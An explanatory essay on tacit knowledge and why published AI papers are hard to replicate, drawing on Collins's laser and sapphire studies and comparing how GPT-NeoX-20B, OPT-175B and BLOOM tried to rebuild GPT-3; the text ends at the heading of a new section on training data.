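# Tacit Knowledge and Why Published AI Papers Are Hard to Replicate

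## What a research paper can and cannot pass on

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. It passes mainly between people who work together. Sociologists have studied it since the 1970s, often in physics laboratories. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers announce their leading results in papers and technical reports, and competent readers often cannot reproduce those results. Some of the knowledge these readers lack is tacit in the strict sense. They also lack knowledge that the developer could have written down but left out, either to keep an advantage or because there was no room. If a rival takes a year to catch up, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay each kind of missing knowledge caused.

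### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network. It consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. Developers first collect web pages, books, articles and computer code, strip out menus and advertising, delete duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each source to use. They choose an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. They also choose hyperparameters, which are settings the model does not learn. The best known is the learning rate.

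The model then goes through pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess raises the loss a lot. In the simplest version of training, the program computes the slope of the loss for every parameter after each batch of text, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. The run wastes machine time if the learning rate is too small, and the loss climbs if it is too large.

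A model's size also makes it harder to replicate. Ben Cottier of the research group Rethink Priorities estimates in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Its 175 billion parameters fill some 350 gigabytes, but the best chip on the market in 2022 had only 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers have to split such a model over many chips, and writing the code to do this is a substantial project.

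A pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Later training stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Developers may train it on sample answers, or use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people or an automatic checker score highly. Finally, they evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

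Published reports cover these steps unevenly. Benchmark scores fill tables, while the architecture usually gets a paragraph with the number of layers. The fullest count is in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025), which surveyed model reports and found that most developers give such basic figures, but many leave out the hardware and the method of spreading the work over machines. Only Dolly 2.0 came with complete documentation of its training data. This makes the field look a little more closed than it is, because other fully open models have been released with their data, code and records as well as their parameters. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) names Pythia and OLMo as open and contrasts them with the Llama family, which is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, but Meta keeps the data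 secret. Companies increasingly treat everything from data collection to architecture as confidential.

People use the terms for getting a result again loosely. Rerunning released code on released data shows whether the files are complete. Replication means training a new model from the published description and obtaining the published result. Emulation means reaching similar performance by any route, without trying to copy the original. Only replication tests whether the description was good enough. A company that matches a rival's scores with its own data and recipe has shown that the performance was achievable, but it may have learned very little from the rival's paper. It may even have had the same idea independently, which Cottier calls multiple discovery and attributes partly to both groups drawing on the same earlier work.

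### Knowing more than one can tell

Even a fully open release leaves out some of what the laboratory knows. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) includes tacit knowledge in its guide to the components of an AI model, alongside training data and code. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell."

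In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave an audience of physicists his stock example, a cyclist who keeps her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. She attends to the ride and relies on many small movements that she could not list. If she turned her whole attention to the movements, she would fall off. Similarly, a medical textbook gives the symptoms of each disease, but a student cannot use it to make a diagnosis until she has learned at the bedside what those symptoms look like.

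Polanyi granted that study can put some tacit knowledge into words. Film of an athlete, for example, may show movements that the athlete never noticed. His remark that any instruction leaves a gap matters more for research papers. The pupil closes the gap by her own intelligent effort, and in doing so discovers something the teacher was not able to tell her. On this view, even a perfect recipe would leave a gap. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how wide the gap is in practice and what instructions leave out.

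### The laser that nobody could build from articles

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got beyond about half an atmosphere. The device, soon known as the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, used electrical pulses too short for an arc to form in the gas. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one of the simpler kind could build another in a few days.

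In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed the people there and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who did succeed had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one, and many failed again after the first visit. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser also failed.

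Readers of articles lacked several details, including the length of a wire, which Collins described half a century later in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A builder working from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead from it to the top electrode. That lead was so long that its inductance, or opposition to sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. A builder who had seen a working laser would have made a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not the distances between them, so a builder could follow it faithfully and still make a laser that didn't work.

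Information could also mislead by being too exact. For another version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible, but a second had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

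Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. Scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so they appeared open while withholding whatever visitors did not know to ask about. A member of Origin said that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let others do it. Collins had studied a dozen laboratories in one new field, and he conceded that someone might still succeed using only published sources. By the time he wrote, an unusually thorough article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances.

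### Sapphire, silk and pork fat

Collins's later case is clearer because everyone was trying to reach the same number. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away after it is struck. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, and for about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat this, but none got above about 5 × 10⁷, and some in the West began to doubt the Russian figure.

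Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that in the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks but only reached a Q of 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in 1999. After a week and about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first time anyone in the West had done so. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

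The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and times the decay. The measurement depends on not losing energy through the thread. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire Glasgow had used, and he kept the suspension as short as possible. Glasgow had pumped the chamber down for two and a half hours before every run, but he took half that time and accepted a poorer vacuum because exploratory runs did not need a better one. The thread had to be greased, and although Braginsky's book mentioned pork fat, no book could give the right amount. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. Above all, he kept making tiny changes to the set-up for days, when the Glasgow group would have accepted the first figure that repeated.

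### Five kinds of knowledge that pass by contact

From this case, Collins identified five kinds of knowledge that one experimenter can pick up from another in person. These categories apply fairly well to model training, though the training examples below are plausible matches, not his findings.

Concealed knowledge is what the first experimenter withholds on purpose, or what a journal has no space to print. An example is the proportions in which a company mixes web text, code and books in its training data. Collins counts concealed knowledge as tacit only in a broad sense and finds it of little philosophical interest, though it may be the most valuable kind commercially. It is better to name it separately from the other four kinds, which occur even when nobody is hiding anything and space is unlimited.

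Mismatched salience arises because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables, and the expert and the newcomer watch different ones. The expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to be told, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. The laser lead is an example. Similarly, researchers who train a model might describe its new architecture at length in their paper but never mention how they cut long documents to fit the model's input, because everyone in their group does it the same way.

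Ostensive knowledge is knowledge that people can convey only by pointing or demonstrating. One of the Glasgow physicists told Collins about the grease, "There's a feel for what's enough." Someone who has watched many training runs has a similar feel for loss curves, and can tell a jump that will pass by itself from a slow drift that means the run has already failed. She could show a colleague the difference at the screen in a minute, but a page of writing might not get it across.

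Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without anyone realising it. A visitor copies the habit, and neither the visitor nor the host notices. Software has many possible examples. A team may keep a default setting from an old program, such as the small constant added to a denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero, and never test another value, even though the stability of its runs depends on this one.

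Collins calls the fifth and last kind uncognized or uncognizable. It covers abilities like forming acceptable sentences in one's native language, which people have without knowing how and acquire only by growing into a community. He found none of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the language of physics. The same should hold between two AI laboratories whose staff trained at the same universities. Model training has no clear example of this kind. The nearest candidate is what researchers call taste, the sense of which experiment is worth running, but taste may turn out to be a set of unrecognised habits that somebody will one day put into words. Computers may speed up that work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that infer experts' knowledge from their decisions and state it in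 words that novices can use.

Collins later proposed a shorter scheme of relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machine-learning papers, classifying the decisions a reader must make to reimplement a paper that its text doesn't settle. A decision is relational if the cited papers and their code settle it, somatic if the reader must also run the program and watch what it does, and collective if the reader must compare many implementations across the field. The somatic examples include how to keep calculations numerically stable and how to schedule the training, while standard ways of preparing data are classed as collective.

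The definition is useful because what counts as tacit depends on the reader and the resources they have. But it has two odd consequences. "Tacit" often just means unwritten, since most of the examples could be explained in a few lines of an appendix. The definition also excludes decisions that a reader could not recover from outside code and experiments, such as the exact contents of a secret dataset.

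### When a copy fails

When a laboratory follows a paper and gets a worse model, the failure alone does not show whether the copy is bad or the original result was false. Collins calls the extreme form of this problem the experimenter's regress. Researchers judge whether an experiment was done well by whether it gave the right outcome, but they can't do this when the right outcome is itself in dispute. Collins observed the problem among physicists arguing over early claims to have detected gravitational waves. Nobody knew whether a good detector should detect anything. TEA lasers did not present this problem, because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke.

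Language models are closer to the laser, because a copy has worked for most purposes if it reaches the published scores on the same tests. Failure is still ambiguous, but less so because errors tend to change results in one direction. In the sapphire experiment, a mistake nearly always lets energy leak out and lowers the Q, so high readings deserved some trust. Bugs in training code likewise tend to make a model worse. The main exception is when a benchmark's questions appear in the training text, which raises the score without making the model better. Rivals who cannot see the training text cannot rule this out.

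Someone trying to replicate a result has to decide how long to keep trying, and it helps a great deal to know that it can be done. A physicist told Collins about building helium-neon lasers, which take enormous patience to line up, and said, "Once you know it will go you can do it." Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success if the result is genuine and none if it is not. After 20 failures, someone who began with even odds that it was genuine should put the chance at about 26 percent, and would be sensible to spend the money elsewhere, while someone who began at 99 percent should still be at 97. The Glasgow group kept going through months of failure because a few days in Moscow had convinced them that Braginsky's people were careful and honest, though they had never seen a high Q there either.

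Even from an announcement with no technical content, competitors learn that the effort is worthwhile, and if they can try the product, they need not take anyone's word for it. But they still don't learn how hard the work was. Collins suggested that experimenters should publish this too, and drafted an example stating that the first success took some 17 months and around 165 runs, and that each new sample now takes about seven runs. This would add only a sentence or two to a paper, but he admitted that it would look like weakness under the present conventions of scientific writing.

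### A claim in three parts

A paper's headline method is the named idea it presents as its contribution, such as a new architecture or training objective. An engineering detail is a choice that the method needs in order to work but that nobody presents as a contribution, such as a data filter, a setting, or a numerical format. The laser and sapphire cases might suggest that undisclosed details matter more than headline methods in AI too, and some people hold this view. They conclude that a developer who withholds details delays others for longer than one who withholds ideas.

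That combines three separate claims about details: they contribute more to a model's quality than headline methods do, they take other developers longer to rediscover, and they are easier to keep secret.

How much a detail matters and how simple it is don't determine how hard it is to find. A badly chosen learning rate can ruin a training run, but a developer with spare machines can find a good one by trying a dozen values. The first TEA laser, built at a laboratory Collins calls Origin, had a plain design that looked obvious afterwards. According to Collins, a British and a French laboratory were within six months of Origin in building the more complicated successor, yet the simpler device seems never to have occurred to them.

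An idea is harder to keep secret than a few hundred data filters, because someone can explain it in a sentence over dinner. But some details are also hard to hide. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read the number and width of its layers from the files, even if the paper omits them. Withheld details can cause a longer delay than withheld ideas only if they are both slow to rediscover and hard to leak. The delay matters more when those details account for more of the model's performance.

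A decision to withhold can affect only what somebody could have written down. That includes all concealed knowledge, but mostly excludes ostensive knowledge and a team's unspoken habits, which even the most generous authors would have left out. A program contains its old default settings whether or not anyone has noticed that they matter, so releasing code passes on some unrecognised knowledge that a paper alone would not. The delay that secrecy causes is therefore the time rivals need when they get nothing, minus the time they would have needed with the fullest paper and code the developer could have released.

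## Three attempts to rebuild GPT-3: GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was about ten times the size of any earlier language model of its type. Over the next two years many groups built models with a similar design, and three of them left detailed public records. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta AI trained OPT-175B, and BigScience, an open collaboration of several hundred researchers, trained BLOOM. None of the three had OpenAI's code or data, so their records give some idea of which missing details caused problems.

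### What OpenAI published and what it left out

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives most of the numbers that someone rebuilding GPT-3 would look for first. It lists the number of layers, width, learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed between parameter updates) for each of eight models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest has 96 layers, a width of 12,288, a peak learning rate of 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 3.2 million tokens, and it was trained on 300 billion tokens.

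An appendix also describes how the learning rate rises at the start of training and falls later, and it lists the settings of the optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into updates. It gives a threshold of 1.0 for gradient clipping, which shrinks an update when the combined size of the slopes behind it is too large. It also explains how the team packed short documents together to fill the model's input of 2,048 tokens.

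Brown and colleagues were fairly specific about data too. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60 percent of the training text. A collection of web pages called WebText2 supplied 22 percent, two collections of books 8 percent each, and English Wikipedia 3 percent (figures are rounded). These shares were not proportional to the size of the collections, so the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI had already cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes with a classifier that favoured pages resembling its curated collections, and the appendix includes the formula for deciding which pages to keep.

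Researchers trying to rebuild GPT-3 could not get its dataset or training code. They could approximately repeat the filtering of Common Crawl, which is public, but Brown and colleagues describe the books only as two collections from the internet, so no reader could tell which books made up those 67 billion tokens. The description of the architecture is also incomplete. GPT-3's layers alternate between ordinary attention, in which each token can draw on every earlier one, and a sparse form that covers only some of them. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier design for the sparse pattern and describe GPT-3's version only as similar.

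The GPT-NeoX-20B paper reports one failure, in evaluation. EleutherAI tried to delete benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug made the program miss some, and training the model again would have cost too much. The paper doesn't report how often the run crashed or what was done to keep the loss from diverging. Some of that work appears in the list of each author's contributions, which credits one person with memory optimizations for "fully half-precision training" and another with experiments on loss scaling, but the appendix on training mentions neither. Half precision means storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32, and loss scaling is a remedy for the errors that this causes. Meta and BigScience both had trouble with half-precision training.

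The GPT-3 paper gives the width of its 13-billion-parameter model as 5,140, but the same table row lists 40 attention heads of 128 units each, which makes 5,120. Meta's team used 5,120 for its OPT model of that size. Readers would have had no reason to check the figure unless they knew that the width should equal the number of heads multiplied by the units in each.

### GPT-NeoX-20B: settings by interpolation

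EleutherAI wanted to give outside researchers a large model that they could download and study. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of 17 authors trained one on 96 Nvidia A100 chips, which the cloud company CoreWeave provided. The paper doesn't explain why the team stopped at 20 billion parameters, though EleutherAI reportedly did so partly by choice. Training a model of GPT-3's size on this hardware would have been very slow anyway. The team reached 117 trillion operations per second on each chip, and at that speed GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations would have taken all 96 chips more than ten months. The 20-billion-parameter run took 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks.

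The team could not search for good hyperparameters at this size, so it used OpenAI's as a guide. Brown and colleagues had not trained a 20-billion-parameter model, but they had listed a learning rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for 13 billion parameters and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 175 billion. EleutherAI chose a value between these two. The full configuration in the appendix of its paper lists this value as 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the main text has 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which is below both of OpenAI's rates. A reader who copied the number from the main text would have trained the model at a tenth of the intended rate, and might have concluded after weeks of work that the method was poor.

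Black and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of this approach. They had changed the architecture, the training text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so OpenAI's settings were "almost certainly" no longer the best and possibly never had been. Some of the changes were improvements that others had published since GPT-3, such as a better way of encoding each token's position. They also ran two parts of each layer in parallel instead of in sequence, which had raised the speed by 15 percent in an earlier program. They dropped GPT-3's sparse attention because it would have complicated the code, which also meant they didn't have to work out a pattern that OpenAI had described only loosely.

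One change was an accident. Each layer rescales its input before passing it on, an operation called layer normalization. With attention and the feed-forward network (the layer's other main part) running side by side, the team meant to compute

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x)),

with the same normalization in both places. The program gave each part its own:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x)).

They noticed the slip when the run was too far along to restart. Later tests on small models showed no difference in performance, but they reported it anyway. If they had not noticed, their paper would have described a model that nobody had trained, and only someone who read the code could have found out. The slip is a clear software example of what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge.

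They trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. The Pile repeats some of its better parts because GPT-3's training mixture had done so. By 2022 most developers were deleting duplicates, but EleutherAI lacked the resources to test at scale whether this helped, and left the Pile unchanged. Black and colleagues call the training data almost certainly the biggest "known unknown" in comparing their model with GPT-3.

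The finished model performed about as well as its size would suggest. EleutherAI compared it with models that OpenAI sold through its API, a service for sending text to a model and receiving its output. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.0 percent without worked examples. A smaller OpenAI model, which EleutherAI assumed had 6.7 billion parameters, scored 69.3 percent, and the largest scored 75.2. The scores were further apart on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25.9 percent, the smaller OpenAI model 19.6 and the largest 40.9. GPT-NeoX-20B beat the largest OpenAI model on two-digit subtraction, 68 percent to 58, probably because the Pile contains so much mathematics.

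### OPT-175B: a replication with a logbook

Meta AI tried to rebuild GPT-3 at its full size of 175 billion parameters. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) call their primary goal "a replication of GPT-3," though they also wanted to use newer practices for data and efficiency. The 19-author team trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. They kept GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, and their learning rates exactly match OpenAI's for the six model sizes up to 13 billion parameters that both teams trained.

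The largest model is the exception, with a listed peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's, and a batch of 2 million tokens, compared with GPT-3's 3.2 million. Other things being equal, both changes make a run less stable, because a higher learning rate makes each step larger and a smaller batch makes the step's direction less certain. Zhang and colleagues say the smaller batch improved efficiency but give no reason for the higher learning rate.

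OPT's training text differed more from GPT-3's. Meta combined collections that others had assembled, including news stories, parts of the Pile and Reddit discussions. It left out some parts of the Pile because they caused sudden jumps in the gradients when the team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. About 180 billion tokens remained after the team removed duplicates. Training was scheduled to run for 300 billion tokens, so the model read each text about 1.7 times on average.

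The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. It needed about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, which 992 chips could have finished in 34 days at their best speed of 147 trillion operations per second each. Breakdowns took up much of the remaining time. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, after testing for faulty machines each time. They replaced more than 100 machines, and because this far exceeds the number of manual restarts, they estimate that the program also restarted itself at least 70 times.

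The loss also diverged repeatedly. OPT kept its parameters in float16, a 16-bit format that rounds very small numbers to zero. To keep small gradients from being lost this way, the training program multiplied the loss by a large factor before computing them, and reduced the factor whenever a result was too large for the format. When the loss diverged, this factor fell towards zero and the outputs of the last layer grew sharply. The engineers learned to restart from a copy of the model saved before the divergence, with a lower learning rate. They chose copies at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink. As a result, OPT's learning rate changed irregularly during training, in a way no one had planned.

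They tried several other remedies. Early in the run they lowered the gradient-clipping threshold from OpenAI's value of 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They replaced the AdamW optimizer with a simpler one, but the loss soon stopped improving, so they switched back. Resetting the loss-scaling factor sometimes rescued the run. A newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's published training code, reduced the growth in the last layer and ran faster.

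Meta published its engineers' 114-page logbook. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* presents this as part of releasing all the company's notes on the development process. OpenAI had not supplied such a record of failures, from which newcomers can learn. The logbook does not show which remedies were necessary, because Meta could not afford to repeat the run with and without each one. Zhang and colleagues at Meta suspect that this is why earlier papers left such details out. If so, the details were a kind of concealed knowledge, though nobody was deliberately hiding them. Researchers could have described what they did, but could not have presented it as the kind of tested claim a paper normally requires.

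The team also published its code and called it the final source of truth on many points. They expected their paper to omit some details because everyone in the field treats them as standard practice, and others because the team hadn't noticed them. Collins found both kinds of omission in the laser laboratories he studied.

It is hard to judge how much of OPT's trouble came from gaps in OpenAI's paper. The paper gave the learning rate, but Meta chose a different one, and lowering it was the most reliable remedy. Meta's choice therefore probably caused some of the instability, although nobody has run the experiment that would show how much. OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it handled 16-bit numbers, however, so Meta had little to follow there.

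### BLOOM: a failed trial and a stable run

BigScience began with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, hundreds of them contributed, and they divided the work among 30 working groups. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write that the project aimed to release a large multilingual model that performed about as well as recent ones, and to document how a collaboration could build it. BigScience did not set out to copy GPT-3. BLOOM has nearly the same number of parameters, 176 billion, but BigScience trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

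Before training BLOOM, BigScience tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100 chips, the generation that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The loss diverged and did not recover. The team changed the optimizer's settings, the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and the gradient clipping, but none of these changes helped. The experiments in *tr8-104B-logs*, BigScience's public record of the trial, are numbered up to at least 11, and the log files of the eleventh date from October 2021. The model's shape may have contributed to the failure. *tr8 104B wide*, a copy of the project's working notes, gives the ratio of the network's width to its number of layers as 512, when 150 to 200 was normal, and adds that the team was changing the model a lot because of instabilities. The final BLOOM has a ratio of about 205.

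BigScience suspected that float16 was causing the problem. By the time of the main run it had access to A100 chips, which support bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer significant digits than float16 but covers the same range as a 32-bit number, so very large values do not overflow. The team used bfloat16 for most operations and kept 32 bits for those most sensitive to precision. According to Le Scao and colleagues, this solved the problem.

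During the trial, they had also found that training was much more stable with an extra layer normalization right after the embedding layer, where the model turns tokens into numbers. But tests on smaller models showed that this made the model worse at tasks for which it had seen no examples. BigScience kept the extra layer anyway, because a failed run would have used up the grant. Le Scao and colleagues later conceded that bfloat16 may have made it unnecessary. If so, BLOOM is a little worse than it might have been because its developers could not tell which of the two precautions they needed. Someone who had already trained a model of this size could perhaps have told them.

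The team settled the rest of the design through ablations on smaller models, mostly with 1.3 billion parameters. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* that the whole exercise had to fit a budget of one million A100-hours. Results at 1.3 billion parameters might not hold at 176 billion, because other researchers had meanwhile reported that models behave differently above about 6.7 billion.

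BigScience (2022) announced that training had started on 11 March 2022 on 416 chips. The run used 384 of them, and the other 32 were spares. It took about three and a half months and went smoothly. One or two chips failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically, and the program saved a copy of the model every three hours. A software bug and a shortage of disk space caused stoppages of five to ten hours. The loss jumped once and soon recovered.

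| | GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 20 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 470 billion | 300 billion planned | 366 billion |
| Chips | V100s, number not stated | 96 A100s | 992 A100s | 384 A100s |
| 16-bit format | half precision | float16 | float16 | bfloat16 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.97 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
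| Tokens per batch | 3.2 million | 3.15 million | 2 million | 4.2 million |

The number format may explain why OPT needed two months of repeated fixes while BLOOM trained with few problems, but comparing one run of each cannot isolate its effect. BLOOM also used half of OPT's learning rate, a batch twice as large, and the extra normalization.

GPT-3 suggests that bfloat16 was not the only way to keep a run of this size stable. OpenAI trained it on V100s, the same hardware on which BigScience's trial failed, and the paper's list of contributions mentions half precision, so OpenAI had evidently found another way. BigScience never learned what OpenAI did, and no longer needed to know once it got newer chips.

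### How close the copies came

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks, using OpenAI's prompts and, as far as they could work it out, its procedure. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, results for both families of models were erratic, probably because the tests were very small. The results with worked examples in the prompt, the ability named in the title of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, are less clear. Zhang and colleagues describe OPT's average as similar to GPT-3's in the text, but acknowledge in the chart's caption that OPT lags behind.

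These averages exclude two tasks on which one family consistently did much better. One is MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, where OPT scored well below GPT-3's published results. Meta's team ran OpenAI's own model on MultiRC through the API and could not reproduce the published scores with it either. At least part of OPT's apparent shortfall therefore came from a difference in testing, and the description of the test was incomplete.

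Scores also differed on tests other than MultiRC. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a story or a set of instructions, Brown and colleagues reported 78.9 percent for GPT-3 without worked examples. EleutherAI used its own program to test OpenAI's largest model and got 59.2. On TriviaQA the figures were 64.3 and 40.9. The gap on HellaSwag may be partly because Brown and colleagues adjusted for the length of each candidate ending on most multiple-choice tests, since a model tends to give a long text a lower probability than a short one. The model behind the API may also have changed, as Zhang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added safety controls to it.

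A rebuilder who scored 60 percent on HellaSwag might therefore have rejected a good copy. Published scores let AI developers avoid the experimenter's regress only if the rebuilder can repeat both the training and the test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a project to evaluate many models on one broad set of tests, describes a field with no common standard for evaluation.

BLOOM is harder to compare with GPT-3. Its developers describe its performance as competitive on a wide variety of benchmarks, but they chose to train it on text that was only about 30 percent English, which puts it at a disadvantage on English tests.

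Jingfeng Yang, an AI researcher who examined why the public copies fell short of GPT-3, attributed the gap to their developers' data filtering and training strategy. The records are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Nobody has trained the same network on both OpenAI's text and Meta's, which only OpenAI could do.

Meta's data changed the model's behaviour. OPT was better than OpenAI's model at recognising hateful statements (it scored 0.81 against 0.67 in one version of the test, where 1 is perfect), but it was also more likely to produce toxic text. Zhang and colleagues attributed both results to the unmoderated Reddit discussions. PaLM, a Google model, did better than both, which they guessed was mainly because its training text was better and more varied.

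BLOOM's filtering reflected a disagreement about values as much as any lack of knowledge. OpenAI's classifier selected pages similar to those in WebText. BigScience could have followed this method, but objected that filters of this kind, which take links from Reddit as a sign of quality, favour American points of view. It defined good text as text written "by humans for humans" and let fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language.

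The training strategies are open to similar criticism. OPT's team raised and lowered the learning rate in response to crises during training, and BLOOM included a normalization layer that its developers knew was harmful. BigScience had also planned for the learning rate to fall over 410 billion tokens but stopped training at 366 billion, so the rate never reached its intended minimum. Each of these could have reduced performance, but none of the three teams measured by how much at full size.

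### Why it took two years

Ben Cottier, who studied how GPT-3-like models spread, found that another developer had trained a better model within seven months of OpenAI's paper. Other similar models followed from twelve months on. The first explicit replication, OPT, took about 23 months, and Cottier later came to doubt that it counts as a success. If it does not, a successful replication took longer than 23 months, if it happened at all, because few people had a reason to copy GPT-3 after 2022.

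Cottier attributes the lag more to a shortage of computing power and attention than to missing knowledge. The dates give his view considerable support. OPT's training run began more than 17 months after OpenAI's paper appeared and took two months, and publication took another four. Even if better instructions had prevented every divergence, Meta's replication would have arrived only a few weeks earlier, unless the missing instructions had also delayed the start. For BigScience, about five months passed between the failed trial in October 2021 and the start of the main run. In that time it also prepared its data and gained access to better chips, so the missing know-how about 16-bit training delayed it by five months at most.

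Most people could not afford to train models like these. At two dollars an hour for an A100, EleutherAI's main run would cost about $350,000, BLOOM's 1.08 million chip-hours $2.2 million, and OPT's two months nearly $3 million. Even a university department that knew everything OpenAI knew could not have paid for BLOOM or OPT.

Black and colleagues took a similar view while the race was still on. They thought the most important thing to know was that scaling up language models worked at all. They called the implementation "very fungible," since so many groups had managed to write their own. Everyone had learned from GPT-3's announcement that scaling worked, though organisations still had to decide that it mattered to them.

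Missing knowledge may deserve more weight than Cottier gives it, partly because people who lack know-how can often make up for it with computing power. A shortage of know-how then looks like a shortage of computing power. Zhang and colleagues estimate that tests, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled the total cost of OPT. BLOOM's final run produced only 37 percent of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and trial runs, evaluation and other work produced the rest. Some of this work would have been necessary even with the best instructions, but the 104-billion-parameter trial would not. A group that can afford the final run but no trials needs the know-how far more than Meta did.

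The lags also measure only when a model was released. What OPT and BLOOM lacked is more visible in their quality than in their release dates, and more months of the same work would not have supplied it. The figures also leave out anyone who tried, failed and published nothing.

Finally, GPT-3 was an easy case because OpenAI had published the learning rate and batch size for eight models, the proportions of the training data and the formula for the data filter. EleutherAI interpolated between the settings for two of those models, and BLOOM's developers also drew on OpenAI's paper for their settings. Replication took two years even with a fairly detailed paper, and it could take longer if a developer published no settings at all.

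Repeating the exercise has since become much cheaper. *FLM-101B* (September 2023) describes training a model with 101 billion parameters on a budget of $100,000. Its developers departed from GPT-3's method by starting with a network of 16 billion parameters and enlarging it in stages, which saved most of the computation. Before training, they searched for good values of three hyperparameters, at about six hours per attempt on all their machines, and then carried the results over to the larger sizes. Their loss curve shows none of OPT's crises. They used bfloat16 from the start, explaining in one sentence that it needs no loss scaling.

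## Training data: what reports leave out and what it is worth

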